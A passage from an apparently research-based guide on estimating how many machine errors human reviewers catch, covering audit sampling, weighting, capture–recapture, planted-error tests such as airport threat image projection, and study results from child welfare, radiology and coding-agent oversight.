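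An organisation that wants a flattering result can get one by auditing very few cases. If Team A's auditors checked only 100 accepted cases, they would have about a 43% chance of finding no misses, and the formula would then give a catch rate of 100%. Webber notes the same perverse incentive for people who evaluate their own searches.

An audit that finds no errors among accepted recommendations still puts an upper bound on how many errors reviewers missed. *Counting the Bandages* uses the statistical rule of thumb that showing an error rate is below *q* with 95% confidence takes about 3/*q* audits with no errors. Auditing 500 accepted recommendations and finding no errors would therefore show that fewer than about 0.6% of all accepted recommendations were wrong. For a team with 320 catches and 9,500 acceptances, that means at most 57 misses and a catch rate of at least 85%. Showing a catch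 rate of at least 95% would take about 1,700 audits with no errors.

Auditing accepted cases takes much more work when errors are rare. If Team A's machine were wrong in 0.4% of cases instead of 4%, reviewers with the same catch rate would miss eight errors in 10,000 cases. Auditors would have to read nearly 5,000 accepted cases to find four of them, and the interval would be about as wide as before. The organisation may have to combine several months of audits, which is reasonable only if the machine and the review process stayed much the same over that time.

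Opinion-poll sample sizes are misleading here. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), a critique of how vendors sell legal search services, objects to saying that a sample of 385 documents has a "margin of error of ±5%", because such a sample doesn't necessarily estimate recall to within five points. A random sample of 385 from all of Team A's cases would contain only about 15 wrong recommendations. If reviewers had caught 12 of them, the estimated catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% interval from 52% to 96%.

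Auditing a sample of overrides can be a better use of auditors' time than auditing all of them. In Webber's simulations, the interval for recall was close to its narrowest when about 20% of the checks went to documents the search had found and 80% to those it had not retrieved. With 1,000 audits, Team A's organisation could check 200 overrides and 800 accepted cases, and the interval would be about a fifth narrower than with 500 of each. But override precision would then also be an estimate, which is a drawback if managers want to give individual reviewers feedback.

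### Oversampling risky cases

An organisation can find more misses with the same number of audits by concentrating on cases where misses seem likely, such as those where the machine's reported confidence was low. It then has to weight the results so that these cases don't count for more than their share.

Suppose 2,000 of the accepted cases are risky and 7,500 are routine. Auditors check 200 of the risky ones and 300 of the routine ones.

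| | Accepted | Audited | Found wrong | Each audited case stands for | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 2,000 | 200 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Routine | 7,500 | 300 | 1 | 25 | 25 |

The weighted estimate is 75 misses and a catch rate of 81%. Without weights, the six misses found in 500 audits would give an estimate of 114 misses and a catch rate of 74%, which is lower because the sample overrepresents risky cases.

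The gain in precision is modest. If these miss rates are right, the standard error of the number of misses is about 32, compared with 37 for a simple random sample of 500. A better marker of risk would help more. The routine cases still need a fair number of audits, since each miss found there counts as 25 in the estimate. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), experts checked reference answers in a test of database queries, including all 73 answers flagged as suspect and samples of the others. Three-quarters of the variance in the overall estimate came from the group that nobody had examined before.

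Some small groups may get no audits by chance. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a literature review, dealt with this by having a second reader check at least two excluded papers from each of 41 categories, for a total of 122 out of 591. After weighting, an estimated 4.5% of the exclusions were wrong, with an interval from 0.7% to 8.4%.

A catch rate calculated without sampling weights can be meaningless. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 200 drug warnings that doctors had overridden and 182 that they had accepted, and found that only 28 of the 382 were clinically relevant. If we count the other 354 as wrong, doctors overrode between 172 and 200 of them. An unweighted catch rate from this sample would therefore be between 49% and 56%, whatever the doctors' true catch rate was, almost entirely because the researchers chose to examine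 similar numbers of overridden and accepted warnings.

### Cases from the same reviewer

The intervals so far treat audited cases as independent. But one reviewer may miss the same kind of error repeatedly, or miss several errors in one afternoon when tired. Ten misses by one person are weaker evidence about the team than ten misses spread across ten people.

The design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, adjusts for similarity among cases from the same reviewer. *m* is the number of audited cases per reviewer, and *ρ* measures how similar one reviewer's cases are, from 0 (no more alike than cases from different reviewers) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of audits by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative. If 20 reviewers each contribute 25 cases and *ρ* is 0.05, the design effect is 2.2, and the 500 audits are equivalent to about 227 independent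 cases. If the 500 cases come from only two reviewers, 250 each, they are equivalent to about 37.

Another method is to resample whole reviewers. *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* (Ying, Maguire and colleagues, 2020) describes it for infants' eyes, since two eyes of one child often have the same disease. For reviewers, the software draws 20 at random from the 20 in the audit, allowing repeats, and recalculates the catch rate from all their cases. It does this thousands of times and reports the middle 95% of the results. If one reviewer made all four of Team A's misses, about 36% of these draws would leave her out and give a catch rate of 100%. With so few misses, this method is a rough guide too, but it shows how much the catch rate depends on one person.

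Cases can also be linked through the people they concern. The Allegheny data contained 27,575 records but only 11,802 calls, because one call can involve several children, so one wrong decision on a call could appear as several misses. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), a study of oversight of clinical AI, sorted its events by case and then sampled them at regular intervals, so that one hospital admission rarely supplied two events. It also kept the full list of events and the probability of choosing each one, so the results can be weighted correctly later.

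### Estimating misses from two independent reviewers

If two people review the same cases separately, the overlap between the errors they catch gives another estimate of how many both missed. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) traces this method, called capture–recapture, to Petersen's 1896 estimate of migrating fish and Lincoln's 1930 estimate of waterfowl. Software inspectors use it to estimate how many defects remain in a program.

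Suppose two reviewers handle the same 1,000 recommendations. The first catches 60 errors and the second catches 40, including 30 that the first also caught. The first reviewer therefore caught 30 of the second's 40, or 75%. If she catches 75% of all errors, her 60 catches imply a total of 80:

*estimated errors = 60 × 40 / 30 = 80*

Together they caught 70 different errors, so about ten remain. Their estimated catch rates are 75% and 50%. *Hepatitis A surveillance* applies the method to two registers of infections, using a version adjusted for small numbers. For the two reviewers, that version gives almost the same total number of errors, with a 95% interval from 70 to 89.

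Auditors still have to check the overrides and remove the false ones. If each reviewer also made 20 false overrides, with no cases in common, and auditors left them in, the estimated number of errors would double to 80 × 60 / 30 = 160.

The larger problem is that the two reviewers must be independent. The first reviewer's catch rate on the errors the second one caught has to be typical of her catch rate on all errors. This is unlikely if both find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones.

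Suppose there are really 120 errors, but 40 of them look plausible to both reviewers. Of the 80 they can find, one reviewer catches 60 and the other 40, with 30 in common. The calculation still gives 80 errors, and catch rates of 75% and 50%, but the true rates are 50% and 33%. If the reviewers had caught errors independently at those true rates, they would have shared only 20 catches, and the method would have given the correct total of 120. When the same errors are hard for both reviewers to spot, their catches overlap more, so the method underestimates the number of errors and overestimates both catch rates.

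This can't be detected from the two counts. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, which used the method on registers of deaths at work, quotes a warning that its assumptions cannot be tested directly. Negative dependence has the opposite effect and makes the estimated total too high. This would happen if one reviewer specialised in arithmetic and the other in missing documents, because they would share few catches. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources so that researchers can examine the dependence between them. A third reviewer would help if she had different training or information, but not if she missed the same kinds of mistakes as the other two.

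A better check is to audit some cases that both reviewers accepted. If ten errors remain among 900 such cases, as estimated, a random sample of 180 should contain about two. If 50 remain, as they do when the true total is 120, the sample should contain about ten. *Reliability and validity of the World Health Organization reading standards* describes a similar check on chest X-rays of children in Kenya. An expert panel examined all the X-rays on which two readers disagreed and a sample of those on which they agreed, and the researchers then weighted the results.

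### Can review time or click patterns replace an audit?

Logs usually contain the time of each decision, so managers may use review time as a substitute for the catch rate, but it is informative mainly when it is very short. Someone who approves a 40-page file four seconds after opening it hasn't read it. A long review time is harder to interpret, because the reviewer may have been reading carefully or doing something else.

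*Counting the Bandages* uses a simple model of checking to show when review time is a good guide to the share of errors a reviewer finds. If finding an error takes *κ* minutes on average, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*). A reviewer with a *κ* of five minutes finds 63% of errors in five minutes and 86% in ten. Review time would be a good guide if *κ* were the same for everyone. But an expert with a *κ* of two minutes finds 86% of errors in four minutes, while a novice with a *κ* of ten spends ten minutes and finds only 63%.

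Review time can also fall because the machine makes fewer mistakes. In the model, a mistake takes ten minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and 600 if she doesn't. With a *κ* of five minutes and a machine that is wrong in 10% of cases, the best review time is about 12 minutes per case, which catches 92% of errors. If the machine's error rate drops to 2%, the best review time is about four minutes, and the catch rate falls to 58%. About 0.85 errors per 100 cases reach the customer in both situations, but a manager who saw only the shorter reviews might suspect carelessness. The paper does not test this prediction on people.

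Click patterns have similar weaknesses. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a proposal for evaluating AI-assisted home searches, suggests tracking how often people accept recommendations and how often they open the explanations. It calls high acceptance with little attention to explanations the most reliable quantitative sign that people accept recommendations without verifying them. But people who know the neighbourhood may not need explanations, and those who open them may be persuaded without checking the recommendation. Ibrahim and colleagues define overreliance as a behaviour, such as accepting an incorrect output, so a high acceptance rate alone doesn't establish it.

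An organisation with audited cases can test whether these measures work for its own reviewers. It could group all the wrong recommendations that auditors found by review time and calculate a weighted catch rate for each group. It should measure review time only up to the reviewer's first choice to accept or reject, because including the time spent writing up overrides would make caught errors look as if they got more attention. It should also compare cases of similar difficulty, since hard cases take longer and probably produce more misses. Even if the measure works at first, reviewers who learn that managers track review time can leave files open for longer without reading them.

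If reviewers turn out to miss more mistakes in short reviews, auditors can oversample the quick approvals, keep checking some of the slow ones, and weight both groups to estimate the catch rate.

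## Can planted errors measure whether reviewers are checking?

If a machine is wrong in 2% of cases, auditors must check about 5,000 cases to find 100 errors. An organisation can avoid most of this work by putting 100 recommendations it knows to be wrong into the review queue and counting how many the reviewers override.

Planting errors shows how often reviewers catch the planted ones. Reviewers may catch natural errors more or less often, so the test is useful only if planted and natural errors are similar enough. Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for about 25 years, and researchers have used the airports' records to check how far to trust the results.

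### How to run the test

The organisation defines the error it wants reviewers to catch, such as a program labelling an X-ray clear when it shows a fracture. It then collects cases whose right answers it has already established and attaches a wrong recommendation to each.

Planted errors should look exactly like the machine's usual output. *The message matters* (2024) reports that changing a computer's advice affected how well people detected cancers in a task where cancers were rare. The planted errors also shouldn't all favour the same answer. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 46 people sorted patients into those with a cold, influenza or dengue, and a system that leaned towards dengue made them worse at judging when to rely on it. If every planted error were a diagnosis of dengue, reviewers might learn to distrust that answer without reading the file.

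The organisation mixes the planted errors with clean cases, which are verified cases with correct recommendations. It uses the clean cases to measure the false override rate. If reviewers override them more often than ordinary correct recommendations, something about the prepared files probably looks odd.

Only the people running the test should know which cases are planted. The software records what reviewers do with planted and real cases, then withdraws every planted case before it takes effect, even if the reviewer approved it. It also has to keep planted cases out of the organisation's statistics and any data used to retrain the machine.

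In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the queue of 14 radiologists at a working hospital over nine months. They gave the patients fictitious names, birth dates and record numbers, and blocked the cases from official reporting. A radiologist learned that a case was planted only if she tried to file an abnormal report on it. None of the radiologists reported recognising a planted case. However, the study tested whether radiologists found cancers, which isn't quite the same as testing whether they would overrule a machine that had called the scan clear.

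### How precise is the result?

If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the exact 95% interval for their catch rate runs from about 71% to 87%. The interval would be just as wide for 100 natural errors, but finding those would require searching thousands of files. With 320 catches out of 400 planted errors, the interval narrows to about 76% to 84%.

The clean cases matter more when the organisation wants to know d′, the measure of how well reviewers tell wrong recommendations from right ones. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) considers reviewers who catch 50% of errors and reject 5% of good work, which gives a d′ of 1.645. With 100 wrong and 100 clean cases, the standard error is about 0.25, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 1.2 to 2.1. Adding 300 clean cases would reduce the standard error to 0.16, but adding 300 wrong cases instead would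 reduce it only to about 0.22, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of false overrides.

Verifying 400 clean cases takes time, but the full set of 500 is a tenth of the 5,000 cases needed to find 100 natural errors. An organisation that already audits its overrides may need far fewer clean cases. Team A, for example, overrode 180 right recommendations and accepted 9,500, nearly all of them right. Its false override rate is about 1.9% whether none or 200 of the accepted recommendations were wrong.

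Some reviewers use an automated checker, such as a program that scans code for faults. Gan and Gan suggest testing the same people with and without it, on new cases each time, and testing the checker alone. In their model, the squared d′ values add up if the people and the checker contribute independent evidence. If the people's squared d′ is 2.71 without help (1.645 squared) and the checker's is 6.25 alone, together they should reach 8.96. If they reach only 6.25, the people are adding nothing to the checker, either because both use the same evidence or because the people defer to it. The sum holds only if the checker reports a graded score, since a pass or fail loses some of its evidence.

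### Fictional threats in real luggage

Airports call their version threat image projection, or TIP. The X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, bomb or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag, and the system records whether the screener reports it. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales's *One year later* quotes a 1964 remark by the psychologist Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was about to introduce TIP at checkpoints. TIP is still in use. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC)'s *Review of key security initiatives* (2025) reported that an ECAC task force had just endorsed two new guidance documents on it.

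A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button. If the item was fictional, the system displays a message saying so, and she examines the bag again without it. Otherwise, colleagues search the bag or test it for traces of explosives. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, explain that a screener who doesn't react to a projected image within a set time gets a message that she missed it. The planted threat therefore disappears within moments, whether or not she spots it.

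The largest evaluation here is *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 1,199,838 projected images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The system had added threats to 2.9% of bag images.

They first asked how many images it takes to tell better screeners from worse ones. They split each screener's results into two random halves and checked whether the people who did well in one half also did well in the other. This measures reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. On average, a reliability of 0.7 took 125 images per screener in a half-year. It took 214 to reach 0.8, which the researchers treat as the minimum when a score has consequences for someone, and 481 to reach 0.9.

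The number of images needed for a reliable score rose over time because screeners' scores became more alike. In the last half-year, a reliability of 0.9 would have taken 728 images, more than any screener saw. The average detection rate had risen, so there was little difference between the scores of good and excellent screeners. They may have become more skilled or come to know the images, and the data couldn't distinguish between these explanations. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

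To test whether TIP scores predict how well screeners detect real threats, the researchers compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people hired by the airport carried real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of the items. A screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation above average had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item, or roughly an 85% chance instead of 79%. An earlier comparison by Mitroff and others found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another. TIP scores seem to identify better screeners, but only moderately well.

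Planted errors are a poor guide to the absolute rate at which reviewers catch real ones. Screeners found projected threats more often than real ones, and Buser and colleagues warn against assuming that someone who finds 90% of projected threats will find 90% of real ones. The gap depends partly on how hard the covert tests were. The odds of finding an item in the most complex tests were about an eighth of those in the simplest.

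The records can also show when detection gets worse. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study of TIP data in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high, then fell faster as the shift went on. An audit that finds four misses a month couldn't show this pattern.

But the airport's data had no usable false-alarm rate, so the researchers couldn't calculate d′. The system kept only totals of the other bags that screeners rejected, and many of those contained too much liquid or a laptop that should have been in a separate tray.

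### Planted faults in software

Programmers plant faults to check their tests. They make a small change to a working program, such as turning "less than" into "greater than", and run its usual tests. If the program still passes, the tests would probably miss a real fault of the same kind. Gan and Gan cite a 1978 paper by DeMillo and others on this method, and note that nuclear plants similarly use simulated abnormal events when requalifying reactor operators.

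Planted errors can also help estimate how many natural errors remain. If reviewers catch 80% of planted errors and an audit of their overrides finds 320 natural ones, there were 320/0.8 = 400 natural errors in total, and reviewers missed 80. This is the capture–recapture method again, with the planted errors in place of a second reviewer. The estimate depends on natural errors being no harder to catch than planted ones. If reviewers catch only 60% of natural errors, there were about 533 and they missed about 213.

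### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

A test can only include errors that somebody has thought of. Over half the images in the European airport's libraries showed bombs, and most of the rest showed guns or knives. High scores on those images are little evidence that screeners would spot a weapon nobody has added. Gan and Gan conclude that the organisation should plant the kinds of error it needs reviewers to catch.

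An office that plants several classes of error can weight the results by how common each class is among natural errors. Suppose an audit of a benefits office finds that 70% of the machine's errors are wrong sums, 20% are overlooked documents and 10% are of kinds that nobody has planted. If reviewers catch 90% of planted wrong sums and 50% of planted document errors, their overall catch rate is between 73% and 83%, depending on how many of the remaining errors they catch. The plain average of the two test results would be 70%, and a test that used only wrong sums would give 90%.

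Even within a class, planted errors can be too easy. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 professional screeners rate the realism of 600 projected images. They considered 34% unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object or lay at a strange angle. Others showed threats where no terrorist would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners rated 65% of the images of loose items in trays as unrealistic, compared with 8% of those showing a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues think that unrealistic images are generally easier to spot, and that threat image projection therefore probably overstates how many real threats screeners would find.

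Planted recommendations could also be too easy to catch. Someone who invents a wrong diagnosis may choose one that the file plainly contradicts, whereas the machine tends to be wrong where the file is confusing. Planted errors can also be too hard. Staff at the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) recheck projected images that screeners often miss, in case the images are unrealistically difficult, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Aviation Security* (2016).

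One remedy is to reuse errors that the machine made and auditors later found. These look natural, but reviewers may remember the cases, and the collection will omit any errors the auditors missed. Airports can instead prepare whole pictures of bags in advance and discard the unrealistic ones. This also lets them show clean bags and measure false alarms. But Riz à Porta and colleagues note that this method works only where screeners can't see the actual luggage.

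An organisation can check whether its planted errors are as hard to catch as natural ones by auditing natural cases from the same period. If reviewers catch 95% of the planted errors and the audit estimate of the natural catch rate is between 62% and 94%, the planted errors are probably too easy. A planted catch rate of 80% would be consistent with the audit, but so would many other rates, because the interval is wide.

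### Rare errors are easier to miss

Planting errors makes them more common, and people find common things more easily than rare ones. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and others in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

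Evans and colleagues found a similar difference among experts. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 planted mammograms in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. In the clinic, where cancers made up about 1% of cases even with the planted ones, the full group of 14 had missed 30%, or 15 of the 50. In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven of those 15. The settings also differed in that the laboratory readings didn't affect patients. The researchers argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, so it probably doesn't explain the extra misses.

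A change in threshold explains part of this. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019) reports that when targets are rare, people become less willing to report one, which reduces both correct detections and false alarms. They also look at fewer objects before giving up. The radiologists likewise had fewer false alarms in the clinic (20%) than in the laboratory (27%), although that difference could be due to chance. Combined with their detection rates, these figures give a d′, which measures how well they told cancers from healthy cases, of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. The clinic had only 50 cases of each kind, too few to establish whether this ability changed as well.

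Most of these people were searching images rather than judging a machine's recommendations, so the percentages may not carry over to loan files or code. But if reviewers react to error frequency in the same way, planting errors will change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. The table illustrates the size of this effect when 100 planted errors are added to 10,000 cases, assuming a reviewer with Team A's d′ of 2.9 who always sets her threshold to minimise her total number of mistakes.

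| Machine wrong in | Cases to audit for 100 natural errors | Share of wrong recommendations after planting | Catch rate before planting | Catch rate during the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2,500 | 5.0% | 64% | 67% |
| 2% | 5,000 | 3.0% | 55% | 60% |
| 0.2% | 50,000 | 1.2% | 25% | 48% |

Planting errors therefore saves the most work in the same cases where it most distorts the result. With the most accurate machine, the test would nearly double this reviewer's catch rate. Real reviewers don't calculate their thresholds and may take weeks to notice that errors have become more common, so the change could be smaller. Evans and colleagues planted their cases slowly for this reason. This still raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to 1%, but they thought the change was too small to affect the radiologists.

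Organizations can also plant errors permanently. The measured catch rate then describes how reviewers normally work, since their queue always contains planted errors. Airports do this partly to make screeners more alert. It may also lead to more false overrides. In a simulated breast-screening task, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding fake targets helped people find more of them. But false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and people became no better at telling cancers from healthy tissue.

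Planting one kind of error may not help with another, either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and others tried for missed rare targets, including adding common targets to the search. Only a burst of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also raised false alarms.

### When reviewers know about the test

The screeners in the European study knew that TIP was monitoring them. This doesn't invalidate a permanent test, because they know it on every shift. If a test lasts only a month, reviewers who have heard about it may read more carefully until it ends, and the result will then overstate how well they check during the rest of the year.

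Knowing about the test can also make people miss real errors. Buser and colleagues point out that screeners who see only projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that no fictional item was present. A reviewer of loan decisions might spot a mistake, wait for the message that it was planted, and lose confidence in her objection when the message doesn't come. It would be safer to process every override normally and reveal the planted cases later, as long as someone withdraws those cases in time.

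Planted tests are hard to keep secret in a small workplace. Besides TIP, the TSA had local staff run about 6,500 covert tests a year with people carrying prohibited items. In 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat these tests at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than they had in the local ones. Officials suspected that screeners had often known about the local tests. At seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted, staff said it was difficult to find people whom the screeners wouldn't recognise, and one smaller airport resorted to new hires, the National Guard and the FBI. The gap later narrowed, which officials attributed to closer contact with the airports about the contractor's findings. Outside testers are also useful because a local manager may not want her own team to fail.

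Rewards and penalties give reviewers a reason to game the test. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their TIP scores, and European rules require extra training for those below a minimum. These scores count only detected threats, so screeners can easily raise them by flagging more bags. Reviewers could also learn to look for signs of a planted case, such as an old date format, instead of reading for errors. Counting false overrides on clean cases would expose excessive flagging, but not reviewers who had learned to spot planted cases.

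### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that a patient could get the wrong treatment if a reviewer approves a planted diagnosis and the software fails to withdraw it. Old cases with invented names, which Evans and colleagues used, avoid this risk because no current patient depends on the answer. With a coding agent, the system should refuse to run a planted command even if the reviewer approves it. Planting errors in live cases is riskier, and probably acceptable only where the software can remove the error at once, as it can at airports.

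A simulated queue avoids this danger because none of its cases are real. But reviewers know they are taking a test, and errors are usually far more common than at work. The radiologists' 12% miss rate in the laboratory would have been a badly misleading estimate for their clinic. A simulation is better suited to finding out whether reviewers can recognise an error at all.

The test also takes time from real work. At five minutes per file, 100 planted errors and 400 clean cases take about 42 hours to review, while real applicants or patients wait. Someone also has to keep the equipment running and check that results are reported. After some US airports got new X-ray machines, software problems kept TIP switched off for a long time. In the 2013 fiscal year, nearly 14% of airports submitted no TIP results, and the TSA had no process for checking who had reported. The TSA fixed this after GAO's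 report. According to a later GAO update, the TSA concluded in 2017 that TIP kept screeners vigilant but was little help in designing their training, because the images appear at random.

Reviewers may object to being deceived. The organisation can ask for their consent in advance, telling them that some cases will be planted but not which ones or when. All 14 radiologists gave written consent to take part in the study, which an ethics board approved. An employee's consent means less if they can't easily refuse, so it helps to agree beforehand on what the results may be used for.

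Many organisations could limit that use to results for the whole team. Evans and colleagues treated the 14 radiologists as a single observer because they couldn't control who read which case. Individual scores are also unreliable without many planted errors. If the airport figures are a fair guide, scoring one reviewer reliably enough to send her for retraining takes about 214 planted errors. At the airport's rate of 2.9%, she would have to review about 7,400 cases to see that many, or around 150 working days at 50 files a day. If 100 planted errors are spread evenly over 20 reviewers, each sees five, and a single miss lowers a reviewer's score by 20 percentage points.

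## What share of machine errors do reviewers catch?

Groups of reviewers have caught from about a sixth to nearly four-fifths of a machine's errors, depending on the study. The lowest figure comes from six novice programmers working with a coding agent, and the highest from students who could check each answer against the picture below it. Most of these studies are small experiments in which the researchers chose the errors.

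### Wrong scores on the child-welfare hotline

Allegheny County's hotline is one of the few places where anyone has measured how staff handled real errors in ordinary work. The software fault mislabeled some calls as "mandatory screen-in". De-Arteaga and colleagues identified them by recalculating scores for calls received between August 2016 and December 2017.

Workers screened out 34% of all labelled calls and 43% of those labelled by mistake. The second figure is their catch rate. "By mistake" means only that the recalculated score was too low for the label, so an investigation might still have found a child in danger.

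The 34% override rate covers both right and wrong labels, so the false override rate must be lower. It was 33% if 10% of the labels were wrong, and 30% if 30% were wrong. In both cases d′, which measures how well reviewers tell wrong recommendations from right ones, is about 0.3, much the same as for the people who judged used cars. This d′ doesn't show that the workers were poor judges of risk, since they could have had good reasons to screen out a correctly labelled call.

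Workers did better when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest. They investigated about the same share of calls that should have carried the mandatory label whatever score they saw, even when the displayed score for removal from the home was more than 12 points too low. When the score was too high, they clearly adjusted for it only in the top band. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite research on Maryland courts, where human errors sometimes produced wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient on violent offenders.

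The investigations support the hotline workers' decisions. Among investigated calls in the 11-to-15 band, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low and for 15% of the others. These figures include only calls that workers chose to investigate, so they don't measure how many endangered children the workers missed.

The workers could have caught an error without noticing anything wrong with the score. Someone who ignores the tool and makes a sound decision from the caller's account and the records will tend to disagree with its score where it is badly off. These workers probably kept much of their old way of deciding, though they didn't ignore the tool altogether. Before the county introduced it, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have qualified for the label, and afterwards they investigated 71%.

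### Wrong advice on medical images

Radiologists did worse in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. In this experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

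When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the right category in 19.8% of cases, moderately experienced ones in 24.8% and very experienced ones in 45.5%. When the suggestion was right, all three groups gave the right category about 80% of the time, so their false override rates were between 18% and 20%. The figures for wrong suggestions are correction rates, and the catch rates may have been higher.

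A radiologist who accepted every suggestion would have been right on 70% of the 40 test mammograms. The published averages imply that the inexperienced group was right on about 62%, the moderately experienced group on about 64% and the very experienced group on about 71%. Only the very experienced group did better than the suggestions alone, and only slightly. That group had five members, compared with 11 in each of the others, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher.

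The radiologists always saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't separate deference from lack of skill. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that the AI system was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. He concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but doesn't measure how large the effect would be in routine screening.

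*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans both with and without an AI program's findings. The program had raised a false alarm on ten of the scans, for example by marking a harmless variation in the shape of an artery as an aneurysm (a bulge in the artery wall). The table shows how often readers rated those ten scans as unremarkable.

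| Readers | Without AI | With the false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 63% | 63% |

Working alone, the three groups were almost equally good at clearing these scans. The inexperienced readers did much worse once they saw the false alarm, so most of their extra mistakes look like deference. However, each percentage comes from only 30 readings. Readers also rated their suspicion on a scale, so someone who was only slightly suspicious of a flagged scan doesn't count here as having caught the error, even though they may have mostly rejected the alarm.

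Readers can also miss a cancer because the machine hasn't flagged it. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they saw the AI's output. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press report on the study, says that with AI, readers also looked at these cases less often and for less time. This study was also small, and its researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

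Clinicians reading electrocardiograms seem to have caught more errors. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) mentions a study of traces that software had wrongly labelled as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, which implies a catch rate of about 75%. In 10% of cases, the error led to unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent clots. The 75% figure covers only false alarms, not cases where the software missed atrial fibrillation.

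### When the evidence is in plain view

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), 169 psychology students classified pictures of fictitious tissue samples. Each picture was a grid of dark and light cells, and the students judged whether the sample was diseased by which colour was more common. After everyone had practised, about half the students saw a label from a supposed AI system above each of 60 samples. The label was wrong for ten samples, all with the same 40/60 mix of colours and none among the first ten shown.

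Students with the AI's labels misclassified an average of 2.21 of those ten samples, compared with 0.69 for students without them. Since there were only two possible answers, this means students with the labels caught 78% of the AI's errors, while students without them classified 93% of the samples correctly. The wrong labels roughly tripled the students' mistakes, even though the task required no medical knowledge and the picture contained everything they needed to correct the label.

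The number of wrong labels followed also varied widely between students. The standard deviation was 3.17, larger than the mean, so some students must have followed many of the wrong labels while others followed few or none. Students who thought the AI was more accurate made more of these mistakes. Their trust may have caused the mistakes, but a student who never noticed a wrong label would also have had little reason to think the AI was inaccurate.

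In a second experiment, students who had worked with the AI kept making its errors after it was removed. Reviewers who have learned a machine's mistakes may likewise repeat them even when its recommendations are hidden. If so, comparing their decisions with and without the recommendations will understate how much they defer to the machine.

### Silent defects in code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people oversee a coding agent. Each of the 36 participants used the agent to complete six short Python tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a "silent" defect that the checks didn't detect. Participants couldn't finish a task until the checks passed, but they were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

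Two-thirds of the agent's first attempts were therefore wrong, half of them silently. Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, a correction rate of 39%. They recognised four others but failed to fix them, which brings the catch rate to 32 of 71, or 45%. The researchers don't give a false override rate, so the results don't show whether people also changed code that was already correct.

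Participants did more than wait for the automatic checks in 65 of the 71 tasks. The researchers traced how far each person's checking went, which shows where the 43 failures occurred:

| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Did only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a particular risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
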